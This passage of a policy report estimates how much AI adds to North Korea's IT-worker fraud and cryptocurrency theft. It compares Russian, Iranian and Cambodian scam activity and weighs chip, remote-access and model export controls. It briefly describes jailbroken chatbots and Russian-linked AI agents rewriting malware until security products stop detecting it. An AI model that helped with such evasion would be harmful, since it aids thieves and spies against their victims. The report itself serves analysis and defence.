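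| One job each, held for longer | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | $42 million | $7 million |

Each stolen identity may support more than one job. Chapman's network earned roughly $84,000 a year from each identity, about 1.7 times the $50,000 used here for one job. If every identity could support 1.7 jobs, 1,200 of them would support about 2,000 jobs, and the full $70 million would be possible.

If AI has raised the real scheme's revenue by a fifth, as in the example with 1,200 identities, then a sixth of today's revenue is due to AI. Published estimates of the scheme's revenue range from $350 million to $800 million a year, so AI's share would be between $58 million and $133 million. Because that range is $450 million wide, revenue could rise or fall by this amount without changing the published estimates.

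The model also leaves out theft by the workers themselves. Chainalysis thinks part of the record haul of 2025 reflects North Korea's growing use of IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. At $35,000 a job, a single theft of $50 million is worth about 1,400 jobs held for a year. A chatbot that gets one worker hired at the right exchange could therefore bring in more money than thousands of tailored résumés. It is unclear how often such thefts happen. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues that IT workers who steal may lack both the skill and the aims of the state's hacking units, and that little is known about how the two groups work together.

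### What other criminals gain from AI

The strongest evidence for a small uplift comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercriminals' own conversations. It draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. The study examines whether AI lets one criminal do the work of a gang, or at least lets unskilled people write their own hacking tools.

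The study found little sign of either. Beginners got little from AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts already circulate and work well enough. Most of those who gained could already program, and they used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check errors and look up how to write a piece of code. Jailbroken models (chatbots stripped of their safety rules) mattered less for learning to hack than many had feared, partly because newcomers join forums for the company as well as the knowledge. AI had more effect in areas that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. The study also found encouraging signs that the safety rules in mainstream chatbots were limiting harm.

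Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out state hackers and serious organised crime, and North Korean teams differ from forum users in their training and management. Lee reports that the state trains selected students in cyberwarfare for three to five years. IT workers have managers, quotas and colleagues who share what works. A hobbyist who finds a chatbot disappointing goes back to old scripts, but a manager with an earnings target can order a whole team to learn to use it.

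The differences could affect the uplift in opposite directions. State training could make it smaller, because a trained hacker needs less teaching than a beginner. The study fits TraderTraitor in this respect, since the group robbed Bybit without any known help from AI.

Although the study by Hughes and colleagues is sceptical in tone, its results suggest that AI gives North Korea's IT workers a moderate uplift, mostly in volume, and the most skilled thieves a small one. A North Korean web developer can't reuse a stock script the way a hacker can, because each employer wants a particular page built. That is general software work, for which skilled criminals did take up AI. The IT workers also send hundreds of tailored applications, which resembles the bulk deception in which the study found the most change.

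Anthropic's newer cases are harder to reconcile with the study. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen AI keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in spring 2026. Two members of another group were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap between individuals and well-funded state teams. Both accounts may be right, since forum posts cover ordinary criminals and Anthropic's cases cover exceptional ones. The models have also improved quickly, so posts written before 2026 can't reflect what the newest ones do.

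### Which data would settle it

The best evidence of how much AI adds to revenue from the IT worker scheme is already in private files. The payroll records of Chapman's network cover about two years before ChatGPT and one year after. Prosecutors or the employers could compare how long jobs lasted, how much they paid and how many each identity held in the two periods. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because the network was growing at the time and its workers may have been slow to use AI. The timesheets held by Flare and IBM X-Force could allow a similar comparison if they cover enough years.

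Account bans by AI companies would provide a cleaner test if employers could match them to the workers' jobs. An employer who later identified a worker could check whether the work got worse in the week of the ban, or whether the worker was dismissed sooner than others. An AI company and several employers would have to agree to compare records, and the test would show no effect for a worker who had switched to another chatbot.

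If AI lets the workers do more jobs than they have identities or helpers for, that shortage should have pushed up facilitators' fees since 2023. Published figures for the facilitator's share range from about 1% in Chapman's case to 20% in DL News's account and about half when an American attends the meetings, but they come from different arrangements and can't show a trend. Investigators could track the trend by recording the fee and the date in every case.

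Analysts could learn more from attempted thefts than from successful ones. If exchanges pooled records of attempts, such as the 57 that Binance blocked, with the date of first contact and how far each intruder got, analysts would have hundreds of cases a year instead of one or two huge ones. A rise in attempts and a shorter gap between first contact and theft would both be consistent with AI use, although more hackers could produce the same pattern.

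Jackson and colleagues propose combining such scraps of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities and assigns probabilities to the possible values of each, which researchers revise as evidence comes in. Their example is phishing, but a network for the IT worker scheme could start with the five inputs of the revenue model. They criticise AI companies' current risk thresholds for relying on tests of what a model can do, which are only weakly linked to evidence of harm. A test might show that a chatbot can pass a coding interview, but estimating revenue also requires knowing how many applicants would have passed without it.

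## Do other sanctioned states use AI to earn money in these ways?

There is little sign that the Russian or Iranian government uses AI to raise money, though both could copy North Korea. Both countries are under heavy sanctions and have experienced state hackers, and people working for both governments use commercial AI models. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes ten Russian and Iranian operations that served state or military ends. Nine involve espionage, propaganda, surveillance or weapons. In the tenth, a Russian buyer uses Claude to spend money abroad.

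### How Russia gets paid

Russia earns most of its foreign money from oil, gas and other raw materials. The United States, the European Union and their allies have restricted the Russian oil trade since 2022, but the UN has not, because Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. China and India became the biggest buyers. Much of the oil travels on ageing tankers with obscure owners, often called the shadow fleet, and Russia has had to accept lower prices. Even so, its annual oil sales bring in many times what North Korea makes from IT work and theft combined.

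Moving the money is harder because many foreign banks refuse Russian customers for fear of US penalties, so a Russian company with plenty of roubles may struggle to pay a supplier abroad. Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange run largely from Moscow, offered a way round this until US, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and web addresses in March 2025. Customers moved to a near-copy called Grinex, which the US Treasury sanctioned that August. Grinex traded A7A5, a token that a Kyrgyz company issues and backs with rouble deposits in a sanctioned Russian bank. An importer can buy A7A5 with roubles, swap it for a dollar stablecoin and pay the supplier without a cross-border bank transfer.

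These services mostly move money that Russians already have, and the same roubles may pass through an exchange many times, so their trading volumes can't be compared with North Korea's takings. AI also has no obvious role in the trade. Russia's oil income depends on tankers, buyers and prices, and A7A5 depends on its deposits and on exchanges willing to trade it.

### A Russian buyer's paperwork

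AI could still help with the paperwork of sanctions evasion, as in the tenth case. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager wanted German-made magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews.

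Claude helped the manager find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, draft requests for quotes in three languages, and work out how much each step in the chain would add to the price. The emails presented the buyer as someone doing foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation. But in briefings to a director, the manager said that European controls blocked direct supply and that the goods would travel through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

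A broker selling sanctioned oil needs much the same help with finding intermediaries, writing to them and hiding who is behind the deal. Some Russian or Iranian brokers have probably asked a chatbot to draft an invoice. Anthropic says such work is especially hard to spot because each request looks mundane, so the lack of published oil cases is weak evidence that brokers don't use AI.

The lack of reported Russian or Iranian IT worker schemes is somewhat stronger evidence, since AI companies have been looking for fake job applicants since at least early 2025. But OpenAI identified the North Koreans by their methods, so a Russian team using similar methods could have been counted as North Korean.

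### What Russian hackers and propagandists do with AI

Inability does not explain Russia's lack of AI-assisted thefts. Anthropic describes an espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It copied whole mailboxes from makers of drone parts and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a stolen drone vision system.

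The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Criminals would try to sell such records or demand a ransom for them. Anthropic reports neither, which suggests that the group wanted intelligence, although Anthropic probably would not have seen a sale made elsewhere.

Other reports of Russian activity fit this pattern. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Russia-linked hackers attacking Ukrainian organisations padded their malware with harmless AI-written code to disguise it. One program, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to translate posts and write batches of social media comments. In August,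 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Anthropic found a French advertising agency and an Istanbul technology company selling influence campaigns. A government could in principle sell such campaigns for hard currency, but the Russian operations that Anthropic describes promoted Russia's own messages. One ran pro-Russian stories daily through a radio station in the Central African Republic and used Claude to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia. The Russian state appears to have been paying for this work, not earning from it.

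The closest Russian parallel to North Korea's thefts is the case of a Russian-speaking hacker with no stated link to any government. Anthropic reports that the hacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The hacker later attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

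Such cases are weak evidence of revenue for the Russian state. Russian-speaking hackers may live outside Russia, and those inside it keep the money they make. The Russian economy may gain when they spend it, but the state doesn't collect it the way North Korea collects its IT workers' wages.

### Iran's oil, cryptocurrency and ransomware

Iran has also relied mainly on oil. In recent years most of its exports have gone to Chinese refineries, through front companies and on tankers that disguise where they loaded. Iranian banks are largely cut off from the dollar, so state bodies also hold cryptocurrency. Blockchain analysts have traced purchases of dollar stablecoins to Iran's central bank, and Israel has published lists of wallets that it ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force with large business interests. Like A7A5, these holdings are mainly a way to store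 and move money. Iran also earns new coins by mining bitcoin with subsidised electricity, but chatbots are of little help with mining, which depends on specialised machines and a lot of power.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is closer to what North Korea does. In August 2024 the FBI and other US agencies described Iranian hackers who broke into organisations and gave ransomware gangs access in return for a share of the ransom. The same hackers spied for the Iranian government, but the FBI thought the government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers were worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency. If so, the ransoms were not state revenue.

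None of the five Iranian operations that Anthropic describes involves ransomware or any other way of raising money. Three propaganda institutions used Claude to plan campaigns and make state messages look like independent opinion. Two linked surveillance units used 16 accounts to build tools for monitoring Iranians, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected people's identities from social networks. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Another user compiled profiles of Israelis and members of Jewish organisations abroad, and another operation tracked US naval forces from public data.

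The fifth operation had the tools most useful for theft. Its operator used Claude to build programs that record keystrokes, steal passwords saved in a browser and copy Microsoft 365 mailboxes. A thief could use all of these to get into a company's payment systems. But the operator built the malware's delivery pages to infect only visitors in Iran, and the malware recorded what people typed into the messaging app Telegram, which points to spying on Iranians. Anthropic saw the operator only build and test the tools, so it can't say how anyone used them.

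Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* reports Google's finding that Iranian hackers have moved on from using AI for help with phishing. They now use it to build attack infrastructure, create elaborate false identities and try to get past corporate security. IT worker schemes also need false identities, so Iran could adapt some of this work to earn money. For now, the only Iranians known to work in such a scheme are developers whom North Korean teams hired to attend job interviews. The developers earn a fee, and the wages from the jobs go to Pyongyang.

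### Why North Korea is unusual

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says AI is making state surveillance cheaper but is not changing whom governments target. AI similarly seems not to have led sanctioned states to new ways of raising revenue. North Korea was already placing programmers in foreign jobs and stealing cryptocurrency when generative AI arrived, so its operatives used AI for that. Russia and Iran were already spying and spreading propaganda, and their operatives used AI for those activities.

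North Korea relies on fraud and theft partly because it has so little else to sell. UN resolutions ban nearly all of its main exports, but none bans purchases of Russian or Iranian oil. North Korea also sells arms to Russia and smuggles other goods, in breach of the same resolutions, but these sales depend on a few partners. Its economy is also so small that $500 million a year in wages matters far more there than it would in Russia or Iran.

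Just as important, North Korea controls its workers from school onwards and takes most of their pay. A Russian or Iranian programmer who gets a remote job abroad, honestly or not, normally keeps the salary. To copy the scheme, either government would have to build a similar system of control or pay programmers enough that they would willingly hand over their wages. Neither government has much reason to try while it can raise money by selling oil.

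| Country or group | Main sources of foreign money | Who keeps the money from online fraud or theft | AI use linked to that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Banned exports, IT workers' wages, stolen cryptocurrency | Mostly the state, after helpers and launderers take a cut | Well documented for IT workers, patchy for thefts |
| Russia | Oil, gas and other raw materials | Mostly the criminals | None for the state in Anthropic's 2026 cases |
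| Iran | Oil | Hackers and their ransomware partners | None for the state in Anthropic's 2026 cases |
| Cambodia-based scam gangs | Fraud | The gangs' bosses | Well documented |

A long fall in oil income would make fraud more attractive to either government. Russia in particular has enough access to AI to do this, as well as many skilled programmers and a large criminal market for money laundering. Some Russian nationals already launder North Korean workers' pay.

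### Scam gangs with no state behind them

Most people who hack for money don't work for a government. In 2024, Google's Mandiant unit responded to almost four times as many break-ins by financially motivated intruders as by state-backed ones, according to the company's *Cybercrime* (2025). Fraud gangs also use AI, in much the same ways as North Korea's IT workers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) gives a clear example. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet. Its members ran several frauds at once. Some posed as romantic partners and then suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or pretended to be police and demanded fines.

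The network used ChatGPT to invent people, translate messages and create images of forged passports and legal notices. Like the core operators of the IT worker scheme, its managers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as writing staff announcements, translating messages between employees, and recording workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people sending the messages may have been prisoners. Both operations depend on controlling workers, but in this one a gang controls them. The gang apparently needed only ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

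The gang's income is much less certain than its methods. OpenAI thinks the gang may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. An earlier Cambodian operation, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", appeared from its own messages to be taking thousands of dollars a day. At $3,000 a day, that would be about $1.1 million a year, compared with around $6 million for Christina Chapman's network.

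Date Bait used AI for more of its work than the IT workers usually do. It bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to estimate how much it could take from each victim in a final payment it called the "kill".

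OpenAI doubts that AI decided whether these scams succeeded. It attributes much of Date Bait's reach to the targeted adverts, and judges that how a scam finds its victims matters a good deal however much AI it uses. OpenAI says its October 2025 report had already found a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, using AI to make existing work more efficient. This fits the earlier estimate for the IT workers, whose gains from AI probably depend on how many identities and facilitators they can find.

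The most automated case is a dating business run by an app studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people on apps that claimed every profile was human. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio still paid real people to make live video calls, with about one real profile for every three artificial ones. North Korean teams also pay stand-ins for live video calls.

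These businesses take small sums from many people, and none attempted anything on the scale of North Korea's largest thefts. A state's training and patience probably help more in robbing one well-guarded company than in persuading a stranger to buy a "VIP card".

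## Can controls on chips reach these schemes?

North Korea's IT workers and Cambodia's scam gangs used ordinary chatbot accounts, and no published case describes either group buying AI chips. Most U.S. export policy on AI focuses on chips. These rules could still affect the schemes indirectly, by limiting the computing power that operatives can rent or by slowing the Chinese companies that publish free models.

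### How the chip rules work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need an export licence and gives each type a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The bureau introduced these controls in October 2022 and has expanded them since. The list measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

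TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score at either length. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

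The October 2023 version of the list set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also covered some chips with scores as low as 1,600 that had high performance for their area. Otherwise a buyer could have combined many small chips into the equivalent of a large one.

US policy towards China then changed direction several times. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of some models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The previous month it had begun requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, but by August it had agreed to grant those licences.

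The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused applications to sell more powerful chips to China, under a "presumption of denial". In January 2026 it moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. The bureau requires that an independent American lab test the chips first, that the seller ship China at most half of the volume it supplies to US customers, and that the seller check that buyers will prevent unauthorised remote access.

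Chips sent to China from a third country, or resold inside China, still face the presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington (2026). President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain chips with similar specifications. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a chip that passes through an American test lab on its way to China would normally incur the duty.

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any, by renting time on a data centre abroad. The bureau had treated such rental as outside its rules since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential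 order now requires.)

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a foreign company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that level have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customer. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

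The bureau wants to stop companies in embargoed countries from training and running advanced models. Its examples of misuse include weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, but not fraud or stealing money, so any effect on North Korea's IT workers would be incidental. The thresholds make little difference to exports to North Korea, since even a laptop needs a licence to go there. The thresholds matter more for exports to China and Russia, where many of the workers live.

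### How much computing the schemes need

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. (They have nothing to do with cryptocurrency tokens.) Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and the number of chips it takes depends mainly on how many tokens the users get through each second:

Chips = workers × tokens per worker per day ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ tokens per second per chip

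Suppose that 10,000 IT workers, the top of Flare's estimate, all use AI every day. At 100,000 tokens each, they need 1 billion tokens a day, or about 11,600 a second. A chip's speed varies widely with the model and how an operator runs it. The table assumes 3,000 tokens a second for each H200-class chip, a round number rather than a measurement.

| Typical use | Tokens per worker per day | Tokens per second, all workers | Chips needed | Cost per worker per day if rented |
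|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, messages and translation | 100,000 | 11,600 | about 4 | $0.20 to $1 |
| Coding with a chatbot | 1 million | 116,000 | about 39 | $2 to $10 |
| Coding agents | 10 million | 1.16 million | about 386 | $20 to $100 |

Résumé writing fits the first row. A tailored résumé and cover letter might take 5,000 tokens, including the job advert and old résumé the model reads. The operatives Nisos studied averaged about 28 applications a day, which would take 140,000 tokens. Coding agents use far more because they work in many steps and reread much of the program at each one. An agent that takes 100 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each uses 5 million tokens on one task.

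The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. If chips ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the first row would need 39 chips instead of four. If all the workers were busy during the same eight hours, peak demand would be three times the average. Memory also sets a minimum number of chips. The largest downloadable models have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so an operator would need about eight just to load such a model, and four would be enough only for a smaller one.

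Even the 386 chips in the last row have a combined TPP of about 6 million, half the threshold in the November rule. Peak demand at three times the average would exceed the threshold, but only if one data centre or a linked group served the entire workforce. But the teams belong to many parts of the North Korean state and seem to choose their own tools, so no single customer would come close to the threshold.

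The demand would also be hard to notice. Suppose a large commercial host handles 40 trillion tokens a day. All 10,000 workers using coding agents would need 100 billion, about 0.25% of that.

The workers don't need their own chips because they can rent access to a model. The Chinese company Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The costs in the table are calculated from these prices. The lower figure assumes that all of a worker's tokens are read by the model, and the higher figure assumes that all are written by it.

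At those prices, heavy use of coding agents would cost between $7,300 and $36,500 a year. A worker who brings in $113,000, the average in the Silverstar case, could afford that but would notice the expense, so money probably limits the use of agents more than chips do. Chip controls could raise prices by making computing power scarcer, but even if prices doubled, a worker who uses AI only for résumés and messages would still pay no more than $2 a day.

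### North Korea's own hardware and research

North Korea has worked on AI since at least 1998, when it developed Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers know little about the country's current AI abilities because it is secretive and isolated, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The study, by Hyuk Kim, drew on state media and scientific journals and found AI work on the response to COVID-19, nuclear reactor safety, war games and surveillance, The Jerusalem Post reported. Kim thought sanctions might have hindered the country's efforts to get AI hardware. There seems to be no public count of its AI chips.

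The study also raises the possibility that North Korea rents computing power abroad through shell companies, according to Data Center Dynamics. It doesn't accuse any cloud provider of serving the country. The November rule would apply to such a shell company only if it rented a very large amount of computing power and the seller knew who its ultimate parent was, which is what North Korea would use the shell company to hide.

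Sanctions also restrict North Korea's access to expertise. UN Resolution 2321, adopted in November 2016, bans scientific and technical cooperation with the country. The government has since promoted special AI courses at its universities, but it is uncertain how much talent and technology the country gets from abroad, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

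This research has little visible connection to the IT workers, who use foreign products. Even North Korean academics seem interested in them. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) describes a propaganda video of scholars learning about ChatGPT, released soon after OpenAI banned accounts from the country.

The strongest sign that North Koreans run models on their own servers is an unconfirmed report by Genians about the espionage group Kimsuky. Even if the report is right, Kimsuky may have no advanced chips, because small language models run on an ordinary gaming computer. Face swapping doesn't need controlled chips either. Unit 42 did it in a trial with an old consumer graphics card.

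### How chip controls could delay better tools

The best argument for chip controls is that they could delay improvements in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A worker who loses a ChatGPT account can switch to one of these models, and no company can revoke access to a downloaded copy. The most capable open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese. Training such models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so if the controls slow Chinese companies down, operatives will have to wait longer for each new ability.

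Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Some of that difference would exist without export controls, because American companies spend more on AI.

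Many restricted chips also get past the controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary of the firm's work. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. The highest estimate for the IT workers, 386 chips, would be less than 0.04% of that total. A million chips would also help Chinese companies train models, which weakens the case for delay. But the November rule may have more effect, because SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

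*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It compares scores on an index that combines many tests and, for each open-weight model, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

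The gap is wider for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that gap on an Epoch AI index of hacking skills, where the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight group. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models and found them four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, puts the gap at 5.7 months.

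| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, citing Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to questions they can see. If so, an operative who uses the model for real work would find it less capable than they expected from its public scores.

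None of these gaps measures the effect of chip controls. Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was only 71 days behind when it came out. Open-weight models can trail for many reasons, including how much a company spends and whether it publishes its best work. Chip controls might account for a few weeks of Kimi's 93 days or for most of them. They could also have caused a delay of more than 93 days, if Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have overtaken American ones by now.

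Even if perfect controls had kept Chinese companies from publishing anything as good as Kimi, operatives could have downloaded Ergo, which is 84 days further behind. Ergo is somewhat weaker than Kimi but still far better than anything the IT workers could get in 2024.

### Does a delay of a few months matter?

A delay now comes too late for most of the IT workers' tasks. By early 2025, the clusters that Recorded Future watched were already using the chatbots of the time to apply for jobs in bulk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, matched the best closed models of September 2024, 130 days earlier. Anyone could download it nearly two years ago and can still run the same copy today.

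Each task seems to be possible at first only with the best closed models, and later with an open-weight model at a far lower price, as the newsletter Interconnects describes. Chip controls can delay the point at which an open-weight model can do a task, but they can't reverse it. Open-weight models have long been able to write a convincing cover letter. A delay could affect the IT workers' income where they depend on tasks that still need the newest models, such as completing a week's programming with little supervision.

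Even there, North Korea would probably lose only a modest amount. If the newest models raised the scheme's revenue by another tenth, they would add $35 million to $80 million a year. A three-month delay would then cost North Korea about $9 million to $20 million for each improvement of that size, and a six-month delay twice as much. These estimates apply only if the workers can't use closed models in the meantime, and so far they have mostly used closed ones.

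Delay could matter more for theft. According to Lyptus Research's study, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. The study also found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 5.7 months, so the best open-weight model can complete tasks about half as long. During those months, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before thieves can download an equally good model. The time is especially useful for blockchain programs that nobody can change after publication, because their owners may have to move the money to a new version to fix a flaw.

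A thief can make up part of the difference by spending more. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours, more than one doubling, when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. Codex is a closed model, and an open-weight one may improve less. But at Moonshot's prices, ten million tokens cost no more than $100, which is very little for someone trying to rob an exchange.

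Some AI models with dangerous abilities can already be downloaded. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The fixes indicated where to look, so the task was easier than finding an unknown flaw. But many thieves would be satisfied with an attack that works for a few weeks, until users update.

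Delaying models that are better at finding flaws in code would also do little to prevent break-ins like those at Bybit and Binance, which depended on deceiving staff and getting payments approved. And hackers can avoid the delay by using closed models, as HexagonalRodent did with ChatGPT.

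## Can controls on models and accounts reach them?

OpenAI can close the accounts of hackers who use ChatGPT, as HexagonalRodent did. Executive Order 13722, signed in March 2016, already bars American people and companies from supplying services to North Korea or dealing with its government, including the government's agents abroad. Providers therefore need no new rule to refuse North Korean IT workers, but these workers are hard to identify because they sign up as someone else.

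### Controls on the model itself

A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file, and a government can try to control that file much as it controls a blueprint. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security did this for certain advanced "closed-weight" models through the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips would take about four months to do that many.

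The 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, since US export regulations generally don't cover "published" technology or software, meaning anything that anyone can get without restriction. A developer could therefore have posted a model online for the whole world, including North Korea, but might have needed a licence to send the same file privately to one foreign customer.

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but the entry for model weights stayed on the control list until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

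Even with full enforcement, the control would have had little effect on North Korea's schemes. It would have required a licence to send model weights abroad, but not to sell someone a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

The threshold would also have missed many of the strongest models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. A threshold counted in operations weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take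 a quarter of that two years later, well below the threshold.

China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, has proposed its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export approval, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers setting up a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface (API). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. An operative could therefore still subscribe to a Chinese model or download one.

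### Controls on remote access

Members of Congress have concentrated on a different gap, the renting of chips. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the bureau license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations, as it does for exports. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

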